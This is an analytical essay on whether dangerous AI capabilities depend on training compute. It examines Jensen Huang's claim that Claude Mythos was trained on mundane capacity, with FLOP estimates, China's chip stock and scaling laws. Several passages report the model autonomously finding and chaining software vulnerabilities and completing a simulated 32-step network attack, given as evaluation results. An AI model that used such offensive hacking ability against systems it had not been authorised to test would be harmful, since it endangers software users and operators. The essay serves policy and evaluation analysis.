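# Training compute and dangerous AI capability: does it take a giant training run to make a dangerous model?

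## The claim that Mythos was trained on mundane capacity

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. The largest models need so much of it that few companies can pay for one, and governments have based rules on this. Some laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a set amount of training compute, and the United States limits which AI chips its companies may sell to China. Such rules make most sense if the most dangerous abilities come from the largest training runs. In April 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that the abilities of Claude Mythos did not come from such a run. Its developer had just declined to release the model because it was so good at hacking.

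Jensen Huang made the claim in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published on Patel's podcast as *Jensen Huang* on 15 April. Patel had asked whether it would threaten American security if Chinese labs had the chips to train a model like Mythos and run millions of copies. Huang answered that "an extraordinary company" had trained Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity, and a fairly mundane amount of it", and that China had plenty of the same capacity. Patel granted that China could eventually train such a model, but objected that American labs would get there first because they had more compute, and that whoever has more compute can also run more copies. They debated for more than half an hour and did not agree.

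### The model and why Anthropic held it back

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose language model that writes text and code and can work through tasks with software tools. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's makers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to that machine. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, which runs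 most of the world's servers, the model chained several flaws together to go from ordinary user access to complete control of a machine.

These are a company's statements about its own product, but later evidence is consistent with them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June about 50 organisations with access had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

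Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the long report on tests that accompanied the model, gives the reasons for withholding it. Staff had used an early version internally since 24 February and seen a sharp jump in its ability to find and exploit flaws. That ability helps defenders repair software, but it would also speed up attackers if anyone could buy access to the model. Fortune (2026) reported that the company feared more large AI-driven attacks within the year. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's measured risks, did not require the restriction. Anthropic decided on it separately, based on what the model could do.

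Anthropic gave a chosen group access to Mythos for defensive work only, under the name Project Glasswing. The group included launch partners such as Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. About 150 more joined in June. By October Anthropic had moved to a three-tier programme in which security professionals apply for access to its most capable models, including a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1.

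A restriction of this sort works only while the developer keeps the model's weights private. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published, so anyone can download, run and modify it, and nobody can withdraw it. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and Huang praised them in the same interview.

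### What Huang's answer contains

The remark about mundane capacity packs several claims together, and they don't stand or fall as one.

Huang told Patel that today's models were "largely trained on Hopper", an older generation of Nvidia chips than the current Blackwell, and that the chips China can make itself, on a process labelled 7 nanometres, are "essentially Hopper". He was talking about models in general and did not say which chips had trained Mythos. His description may not fit Mythos well, because Anthropic does much of its computing on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which compete with Nvidia's. Huang himself said earlier in the conversation that all the growth in both came from Anthropic.

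He did not say how much compute was used. "Mundane" is a relative term, and an amount of compute that is ordinary compared with the world's stock of chips can still be more than nearly every organisation could obtain.

The words "an extraordinary company" are important to the argument. If an ordinary number of ordinary chips produced an exceptional model, something else made the difference, such as the researchers, their methods or their data. Huang later made roughly this point. He said that chip technology alone improves by about 25% a year, whereas better computer science can still yield tenfold gains, and that most advances in AI have come from better algorithms. He also said that China has half the world's AI researchers. Patel reasonably replied that researchers need compute too. American labs and the heads of Chinese labs call compute their bottleneck, because good researchers get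 more done when they can run more experiments. If he is right, part of what made the company extraordinary was compute that isn't counted in the final training run.

Huang argued that China already has enough computing capacity because it makes 60% or more of the world's "mainstream" chips (a category much wider than AI chips), it has cheap energy and empty data centres with power, and Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, had shipped "millions". He thought China could make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, because export controls prevent it from getting the machines for making the most advanced chips. He thought China's memory chips might also be slower by nearly the same factor.

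Huang replied that the worry about Mythos requires a certain amount of compute, and that China has "already reached that threshold and beyond", even though he at one point put American compute at a hundred times that of anywhere else. Patel denied that there was any such threshold. He said "any marginal compute is helpful", because more of it trains a better model sooner and runs more copies. Both can be right, since a country may own enough chips to train one Mythos and still arrive a year late, or be able to run only a thousand copies where a rival runs a million.

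### Who gains from which answer

Nvidia sells the chips whose export is in dispute. Huang had spent the previous year pressing the Trump administration to relax the controls, according to The Star's *Nvidia’s Huang says Mythos shows need for US-China AI dialogue*, a Bloomberg report, and in December 2025 the president agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which is not its best chip. If China can train a model like Mythos anyway, the controls reduce Nvidia's sales and do little for safety. The argument is still slightly odd coming from a chip seller, since chip sellers usually argue that better AI needs more chips. Patel pressed him on this, arguing that Chinese labs want Nvidia's chips because they are better, and that better means more compute. Huang answered that they were better because they were easier to program and had more software available for them.

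Nvidia also has a stake in Anthropic. The Star put it at US$10 billion, alongside a commitment by Anthropic to take up to one gigawatt of computing capacity from Nvidia. As an investor and supplier, Nvidia may well know things about a training run that outsiders do not. But Huang cited no such knowledge and gave no figure, so his remark is best read as an informed opinion.

Anthropic has the opposite interest. It competes with Chinese labs, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the H200 decision a "mistake". In the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic concluded that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. A model that is both very dangerous and hard to copy would support that argument. Patel said he did not know whether selling chips to China was good and that he liked to argue against his guests.

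The dispute has since hardened. Amodei wrote in July 2026 that "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China". *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Huang told two House committees on 1 December that the controls would give Huawei a protected home market. Huang had resigned before that testimony, but Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November while an internal inquiry into the company's compliance with export controls was still open, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026).

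Huang's statements about which chips are in China are less credible than they were. For years he had said he was certain that nobody was diverting Nvidia's products there. During nearly twelve hours of questioning, he mostly said that he did not recall or did not know, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Dylan Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts are now in China. The committees have not established any diversion. If the estimate is right, it supports Huang's claim that China has chips but weakens his claim that it could do as well with its own.

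### How to count training compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre. People often confuse the two because their abbreviations look alike.

Huang's point about older chips is easier to judge when the type of chip is kept separate from the amount of training compute. Suppose a training run needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second. Two thousand such chips finish in about 43 days. Four thousand chips that are half as fast finish in the same time if the network between them keeps up, though they need more electricity and wiring. Slower chips can therefore supply the same amount of training compute, but at a higher cost.

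Training compute includes the compute used in every stage of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text and code. Further training, called post-training, then turns this predictor into something useful. Much of this today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic check or another model scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Anthropic says it pre-trained Mythos on web text, public and private datasets and text generated by other models, then followed this with "substantial post-training".

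Running the finished model is called inference. It takes compute beyond what training used, called inference compute, which grows with every user and task. Patel's contrast between a thousand AI hackers and a million is about inference.

For pre-training there is a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. When one token passes through the model, each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 FLOP per weight. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much compute, or another 4 FLOP per weight. The total is 6 FLOP per weight per token. The rule omits some smaller computations but is accurate enough to compare runs that differ by factors of ten.

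The word "active" matters because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a convenient example, since its makers published the numbers. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, describe a model of about a trillion parameters that consists largely of 384 "experts", blocks of weights of which the model picks eight for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, leaves 32 billion parameters active. The team pre-trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens, using Nvidia H800 chips, a Hopper version made for the Chinese market. So:

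6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using the full trillion parameters by mistake would give about 10^26, more than thirty times the correct figure. The design also gives some support to Huang's claim that mixture-of-experts models are among the inventions that save compute. In the team's small-scale experiments, the least divided model needed 1.69 times as much compute to reach the same prediction error as a model that split its weights into many more experts, with the same number active.

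The figure of 3 × 10^24 excludes whatever compute the Kimi Team used for reinforcement learning after pre-training, and the compute other models used to rewrite parts of the training text. For a model like Mythos, whose value lies in carrying out long tasks, the later stages could be a large share of the total, so an estimate based on pre-training alone could be far too low.

Running a model takes only the forward pass, which uses 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, or about 6 × 10^10 FLOP per token for Kimi K2. The compute used to pre-train Kimi K2 could therefore generate about 46 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text for one user, but not so much for a state that wants to run a million agents around the clock.

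### Two questions in one

Rules about dangerous models can use a capability threshold or a compute threshold. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability, such as attacking a company network unaided, at which stricter safeguards or rules apply. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute, such as 10^25 FLOP, at which a legal duty or limit applies. Kimi K2's pre-training used about a third of that amount. Anthropic held back Mythos because of the abilities it found when testing the model. Compute thresholds exist because a developer can calculate the FLOP of a run in advance but can't test a model before it exists. They are useful to the extent that training compute predicts ability.

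Huang uses "threshold" to mean both an amount of compute and a capability. He speaks as if owning that much compute were the same as having the capability, yet he credits the capability to an extraordinary company. His dispute with Patel conflates two questions in the same way.

Whether others can train a model like Mythos depends on the chips they have or can rent, their people, and how quickly methods spread. For security, when they can do it matters as much as whether they can, because a delay gives defenders time to repair software. A separate question is whether compute is what made Mythos dangerous. Anthropic attributes the model's hacking ability to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which leaves open how much of that strength came from the size of the training run and how much from data, training methods and the tools around the model. Compute may have been decisive, but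 in an amount that China can muster, in which case chip controls would do little more than delay a Chinese equivalent. Or skill may have been decisive, in which case a rival with plenty of chips could fail to produce a comparable model, while a clever lab with a small budget could produce one using less compute than any legal threshold.

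## How much compute that was, and by what measure it is ordinary

Anthropic has not published how much compute or how many chips it used to train Claude Mythos. One of its few public hints is about an older and much smaller model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to a note that Willison (2025) posted, Anthropic said early in 2025 that this model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model", that it had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and that later models would be much bigger. Anyone checking Huang's word "mundane" therefore has to use outside estimates. These differ by a factor of two or three, but that difference matters less than the choice of what to compare them with.

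### Estimates of the run

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training runs, describes several ways to estimate training compute in its method notes, *Estimation*. It prefers to calculate the number of operations from a model's size and the amount of text it learned from, as in the calculation for Kimi K2. That doesn't work for Mythos, because Anthropic keeps both numbers private. Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores instead, but those estimates can't test Huang's claim because they assume that strong models took a lot of compute. Epoch AI itself advises leaving them out of any study of how compute relates to scores.

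The remaining method estimates compute from the hardware used. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the length of the run and utilisation, which is the share of top speed that the chips sustain in practice. Utilisation is typically 30 to 50% for large runs, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips.

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took this route in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), which he published just before Anthropic announced Mythos. He first guessed about 10^27 FLOP from Anthropic's overall supply of compute, then lowered the guess to about 5 × 10^26 and gave his working. Project Rainier, a campus of Amazon data centres that Anthropic uses, had about 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips in November 2025. At full speed they could do about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month. Greenblatt supposed that the run took a third of the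 campus for three months at 30% utilisation:

1.7 × 10^27 × 3 × 1/3 × 0.3 ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

A commenter on the essay got a higher figure by starting from electricity. The commenter estimated that leading AI companies each had one to two gigawatts of capacity in late 2025, and that 300 megawatts of it would power about 300,000 Trainium2 chips. Running those chips for three months at 40% utilisation would give 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The commenter also estimated that a model that could make good use of 10^27 FLOP would have about 1.2 trillion active parameters, assuming 120 training tokens per active parameter. Such a model would have nearly forty times as many active parameters as Kimi K2 and train on about nine times as much text.

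Both calculations estimate how much compute Anthropic could have used. Nobody outside the company observed a third of the campus being used for Mythos. At least one of Greenblatt's inputs may be too low. He counted 500,000 Trainium2 chips, each with about two-thirds the computing speed of an Nvidia H100, the standard Hopper chip. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the campus at around 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, meaning the computing speed of 500,000 H100s. With that larger figure, his method gives almost 8 × 10^26.

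Epoch AI labels estimates of this type "speculative" and says they could be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. For Mythos, the top of that range is about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which is impossible because it is more than twice what a million H100s, roughly Anthropic's whole fleet at the time, could have done in three months. A figure between 10^26 and a few times 10^27 FLOP seems reasonable. The round number 10^27 is convenient, but it is more likely to be too high than too low.

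Epoch AI's records don't settle the question. Epoch AI names Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that reproduces Epoch AI's list of the largest runs, shows no Anthropic model in the top eight. Anthropic's absence is probably due to missing data, since Epoch AI has had little information about closed models released after early 2025.

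### From FLOP to chips

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation it sustains 4 × 10^14. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so in that time one chip completes about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A run of 10^27 FLOP then needs:

10^27 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 320,000 chips

Reasonable changes to the assumptions move this a long way. The table gives the number of chips for a 90-day run.

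| Assumptions | For 10^27 FLOP | For 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 320,000 | 160,000 |
| The same at 30% utilisation | 430,000 | 210,000 |
| The same at 50% utilisation | 260,000 | 130,000 |
| H100, 8-bit numbers, 40% utilisation | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| Chip half as fast, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 640,000 | 320,000 |
| Chip a third as fast, 16-bit, 40% utilisation | 960,000 | 480,000 |

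The number format is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, and an H100 handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Epoch AI doesn't adjust its FLOP counts for this, so a developer who trains in 8 bits can reach the same count with about half as many chips. The commenter on Greenblatt's essay thought 8-bit training was probably standard for leading models by then.

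The rows for slower chips correspond to Patel's point to Huang that Huawei's Ascend 910C offered about a half to a third of the performance of Nvidia's H200, which does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100 but has more memory. Huang answered that the Chinese "use twice as many". Using two to three times as many chips would make up the difference, if the Chinese have that many.

A developer short of chips can also train for longer. Doubling the run to 180 days halves every number in the table. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training runs since 2018 to longer training times. A longer run delays the release, though, and competitors' methods and chips improve in the meantime.

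The 8-bit row is the right one for comparison with data centres, because Epoch AI measures them in H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision. It counts each H100 as 1,979 trillion operations per second, according to a copy of its method notes in *Largest AI Data Center*. On that basis, Mythos needed the equivalent of 80,000 to 160,000 H100s for three months, or twice as many if Anthropic trained it in 16 bits.

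### What a leading lab would find ordinary

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025, and lists it at about 3 × 10^26. At that growth rate, a leading model a year later would take about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos by the end of February 2026, so if Mythos took 10^27 FLOP to train, it would be slightly below the trend. If it took 5 × 10^26, it would only equal Grok 4, a model from the year before.

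By this standard Huang is right. Mythos was probably a normal size for a large run at the time, and it may not have been the largest. Leading developers don't set a record with every model. According to the same list, OpenAI's GPT-5 used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly a sixth of the compute of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Late in 2025 Epoch AI projected that the largest run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents, far more than even 320,000. But these comparisons are with the largest runs in the field. A run of 10^27 FLOP is more than 300 times the pre-training compute of Kimi K2, one of the better open-weight models of 2025.

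The run also looks manageable compared with Anthropic's own fleet. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had access to a million or more H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based partly on an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. A run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied between a sixth and a third of that fleet for three months, depending on the number format. That is a serious commitment for a company that also has to serve customers, but it leaves most of the fleet free for other work.

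Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation worldwide at the time, and the run would have needed 1 or 2% of that capacity. But few organisations could assemble that much. OpenAI had around 1.7 million H100-equivalents, and xAI, with the smallest fleet for which Epoch AI gives an estimate, had 600,000 to 700,000. Outside a handful of American companies, using 160,000 H100-equivalents for a single run would have been highly unusual.

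Huang also called the *type* of capacity mundane, which may be truer than he realized. If Mythos was trained on Trainium2 chips, as Greenblatt assumes, those chips were slower than Hopper chips.

### China's chips in total

Huang said that the "millions" of chips Huawei had shipped were "way more than Anthropic has". SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, counted 507,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in 2024 and expected 805,000 in 2025, for a total of about 1.3 million. If each chip does between a third and a half of an H100's work, that total is equivalent to roughly 440,000 to 660,000 H100s. Anthropic's fleet is well above that, so Huang's comparison is wrong, even if 1.3 million can reasonably be rounded to "millions".

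ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has also legally bought foreign chips equivalent to over 460,000 H100s, with a likely range of 395,000 to 570,000. Nearly half of this compute comes from about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia sold in China until April 2025. The H20 is slow at arithmetic, so these are equivalent to only 224,000 H100s, though it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models.

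Together these sources suggest that China had around a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Official figures are consistent with this. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that the country had reached 788 exaFLOP per second at 16-bit precision by June 2025 (an exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP), and that the market research firm IDC expected 1,037 by the end of the year. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, the year-end figure is equivalent to about a million H100s. The agreement may be partly luck, since the official total could include older equipment of little use for training.

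Smuggled chips would add to it. If the estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts is right, they roughly equal Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025.

On these figures, China as a whole had three to six times the chips needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP. So Huang's claim that China has passed the threshold is true of the national stock. But "abundantly available" overstates the supply, because the chips are split among many companies, which need much of that stock to run models for their users. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run models, and has no current plans to train on them.

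Counting FLOP per second also overstates how useful Chinese chips are for training. Epoch AI describes their software as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. Developers can train on domestic chips when they must, at extra cost. Utilisation on those chips would probably be at or below the low end of the table's range.

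### The largest cluster in one place

Developers can spread a run over several sites, but training is easier when all the chips sit close together on a fast network, because they have to exchange results constantly. The best way to judge whether a Chinese lab could have trained Mythos is therefore to look at the largest cluster it could use.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is among the largest in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates its capacity from satellite images, partly from whether the cooling-tower fans are turning. In March 2026, a month before Huang's interview, one building was running, with about 19,000 H100-equivalents. A second opened in May and a third in August, bringing the site to 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts.

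At 8-bit precision and 40% utilisation, the site as it stood in March would have needed just over a year for 5 × 10^26 FLOP and more than two years for 10^27. As it has stood since August, it would need three months and six months respectively. By this measure, Huang's claim was false when he made it in April but became plausible in August, at least for the lower estimate of Mythos.

Horinger wasn't the only candidate in April. Globaia, which reproduces Epoch AI's data, shows an Alibaba site at Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing, with about 213,000 H20s in January 2026. By ChinaTalk's conversion, those are equivalent to about 32,000 H100s, enough for 5 × 10^26 FLOP in seven or eight months. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. If those chips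 were comparable to Huawei's 910C, three months of training on them would yield 5 to 8 × 10^25 FLOP at 16 bits, a tenth to a sixth of Greenblatt's lower figure.

The American sites are much larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report that puts Horinger's capacity at 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis. The comparison uses the August figure in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), 1,112,000 H100-equivalents. The institute's trends page has since raised that figure to 1.5 million, which would bring Horinger down to about 5%. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centre in the world reached 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024, almost exactly two years before Horinger did.

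But a Chinese lab doesn't have to train in China. American rules don't limit how much computing it can rent from American cloud companies, including on Blackwell chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that nobody outside those companies knows how much China rents. A lab that rented 100,000 Blackwells abroad would have a better cluster than Horinger, and those chips would not appear in any count of China's chips.

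### "100x more"

No national count comes close to Huang's figure for the American lead. Tao cites Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about 70% of the world's AI compute and China about 15%, roughly a fivefold gap. Tao also cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that the American advantage in high-performance clusters could be as much as tenfold. The gap between the largest sites is about fourteenfold, or somewhat more using the newer figure for Colossus 2.

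The closest figure to a hundredfold gap is in the supply of new chips. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, known as HBM. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026, narrowing to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. This compares the two companies' production, not the compute their countries own. The estimate is also evidence against Huang's assurance to Patel that China has "plenty" of memory.

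The exaggeration doesn't contradict his claim about the threshold, because even a very large training run needs only a small share of a rich country's chips. The United States had perhaps 11 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if its share was 70% of the chips then in operation. Working together, 1% of those, or 110,000, could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in a little over four months at 8-bit precision.

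### What the final run leaves out

All of these figures cover only the compute used in a single successful run. They exclude the many smaller models that researchers train beforehand to find out which data, settings and designs work, and any larger runs that failed or disappointed. They also exclude the compute used to run other models that generate or filter training text.

Epoch AI, drawing on reporting by The Information, estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 160,000 to 320,000 H100s for 90 days. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per chip per hour, that would cost about $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion, or between a sixth and a third of the year's training budget. The comparison is rough, because the $4.1 billion also paid for other Claude models and part of the Mythos run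 may have fallen in 2026. Still, it suggests that the research behind a model like Mythos uses several times as much compute as the run that produces it.

This weakens Huang's position more than any estimate of the run itself does. A lab with just enough chips for 10^27 FLOP can attempt Mythos once, and only if it already knows what to do. Anthropic's researchers could test ideas on hundreds of thousands of other chips, and the company's spending on compute has since risen to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The first lab to succeed has to pay for its failed experiments as well as the final run. A later lab can skip some experiments because it knows the result is possible and may have learned parts of the method from published work or former employees.

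## What training compute contributes to a dangerous capability

Even an exact FLOP count for Mythos would not show whether compute made it dangerous. People who say that compute makes models dangerous may mean any of four things:

- Enough compute is sufficient. Every model above some amount of training compute is dangerous.
- Some compute is necessary. No model below some amount is dangerous.
- Compute predicts danger. Ranking models by compute roughly ranks them by danger.
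- Compute adds danger. If a developer enlarges a training run and changes nothing else, the resulting model is more dangerous.

Good evidence for the last claim is little evidence for or against the others. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest person in a town is rarely its best player. Different rules also depend on different claims. A law that requires developers to report their largest training runs works reasonably well if compute predicts danger, whereas export controls meant to stop a rival from building a dangerous model depend on compute being necessary.

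### What scaling laws predict

The best evidence that compute adds ability comes from scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to the results of many training runs of different sizes. These formulas predict a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at Google DeepMind and fitted this formula:

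L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model with infinite training text would still have, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data, and their sum is the reducible loss. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

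The fit takes its usual name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. For Chinchilla the formula gives:

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

With ten times the compute, split evenly, N and D each grow by a factor of about 3.2:

1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 ≈ 1.86

The reducible loss has fallen by 29%. A developer who divides each budget optimally does slightly better. Both penalties then shrink in proportion to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.154 with the published values. Since 10^−0.154 is about 0.70, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%. Halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

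*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from a chart in the original paper and found that the published values fitted it poorly. The refit has a ≈ 0.35 and b ≈ 0.37, which makes the exponent −0.178. With those values, ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%, and halving the loss takes about 50 times the compute. Extra compute therefore reduces loss somewhat more than the published values implied, but each further improvement still takes far more compute than the last.

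The Chinchilla fit is now mostly outdated. It found that a fixed training budget gives the lowest loss at about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers now train smaller models on far more tokens than that, because a smaller model costs less to run afterwards. In a mixture-of-experts model, the parameter count N could mean all the parameters or only the active ones. The formula's constants were also fitted to one dataset, and better text changes them. The largest omission from the formula is post-training.

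Models trained with similar amounts of compute can differ in capability. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla beat the company's earlier model Gopher on most tests, though both used about the same amount of training compute. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text.

The claim that compute adds ability has stronger support. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* uses Meta's Llama 3 models as a natural experiment. Meta released eight text-only versions within eight months of 2024, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, so its methods had little time to improve between them. Benchmark scores rose with pre-training compute. The experiment is imperfect because Meta made the smallest models partly by cutting down larger ones and training the results to imitate larger models. But that should have narrowed the gap in scores between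 small and large models.

### Why a smooth loss curve doesn't say when a skill appears

In the example above, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the total loss by less than 4%. The formula doesn't predict whether a model becomes able to break into a network at a loss of 1.94, at 1.86 or only at a much lower loss. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text relates to attacking computers.

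Many dangerous tasks also require a long series of steps. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has a 32-step simulated attack on a company network called The Last Ones. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each step right, independent of the others, it finishes 3% of the time. At 95% it finishes 19% of the time, and at 98% more than half the time. Real models can retry failed steps, so this arithmetic is only an illustration, but actual results show a similar pattern. According to *How good is Mythos?*, Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest earlier Claude model, completed 28 of the 32 steps in the best of its ten attempts and never finished. Mythos finished in three of ten attempts, although its improvement in steps completed was only moderate.

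The blogger Scott Alexander made this argument about Mythos in a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos #3*. Scores on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, had risen from 17% to 100% over eighteen months, and a badly chosen test can make any steady improvement look sudden. For example, an AI that gains one IQ point a year will one day jump from 0% to 100% on tasks that require an IQ of 120. *Claude Mythos #3* answers that sometimes those tasks are the ones that matter. This seems right for hacking, because an attacker who completes 28 of 32 steps has usually stolen nothing, so defenders will notice the sudden change rather than the steady improvement behind it.

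Attempts to forecast particular skills from compute have had mixed results. Owen (2024), in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, extrapolated scores to models with ten times as much compute. The forecasts missed by about 6 percentage points for the average over a large set of tasks and by about 18 for individual tasks, which is often the difference between a model that can't do something and one that usually can. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, found that scores followed a simple trend in only 39% of the cases they reviewed. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, had more success. They trained small models directly on a task to bring out a skill early, and could then tell whether it would appear in ordinary models with up to four times as much compute. That gives a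 developer useful warning when planning its next run, but a law has to cover a much wider range of compute.

Extrapolating from release dates sometimes works better. *How good is Mythos?* fitted trend lines to the best past scores by release date, and Mythos landed almost exactly on the line for CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws in real software. But this method requires an existing test on which earlier models score above zero. Anthropic saw early in training that Mythos would probably be very strong in general, and learned how well it could attack software by testing it.

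### Two models with the same compute

Two models can have the same number of parameters, tokens and FLOP even if the developer of one replaces every text on computer security and biology with other text. Their loss would also be nearly the same. If security texts were 0.5% of the total and the filtered model's loss on them is 50% higher, its average loss rises by only 0.25%. On the published Chinchilla fit, training a model of that size with about 12% less compute would raise its loss by the same amount. A regulator who saw only the FLOP and the loss would therefore see almost no difference between the two models.

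O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran a small version of this experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with and without text about dangerous biology. The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and about as well on other subjects. The filtering also withstood extensive retraining on the missing material. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so filtering protects less well once a model can search the web.

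So a lot of compute isn't enough to make a model dangerous in biology. Hacking is harder to filter out of training data because much of it is ordinary programming skill used differently. A model trained without any security manuals may still be able to identify why a program writes past the end of its memory, and can work out a good deal about hacking from that. A model trained with a lot of compute on a lot of code will probably be able to attack software unless its developer takes steps to prevent it.

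A large training run can produce a disappointing model even with ordinary data. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and did not clearly beat its best competitors. On Greenblatt's lower estimate, Mythos used about as much compute as Grok 4, which caused no comparable alarm about hacking when xAI put it on general sale in 2025. These cases are stronger evidence against the idea of a dangerous amount of compute than the imaginary pair is, because their developers were trying to make the strongest model they could.

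Some training compute is necessary, since an untrained model can do nothing, but that claim is useful only if it specifies an amount. The amount depends on the task and the date. Some narrow biological models need very little compute, and better methods keep lowering the requirement for general models. We can't infer the minimum from Mythos, because one success at 5 × 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP doesn't tell us how the same team would have done with a tenth as much.

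The minimum also depends on what counts as training compute. If a large model writes the training text for a small one, training the small model may take little compute, even though it would be much weaker without the compute used to train the large one. Epoch AI raises this problem in its work on GPT-5 but does not resolve it.

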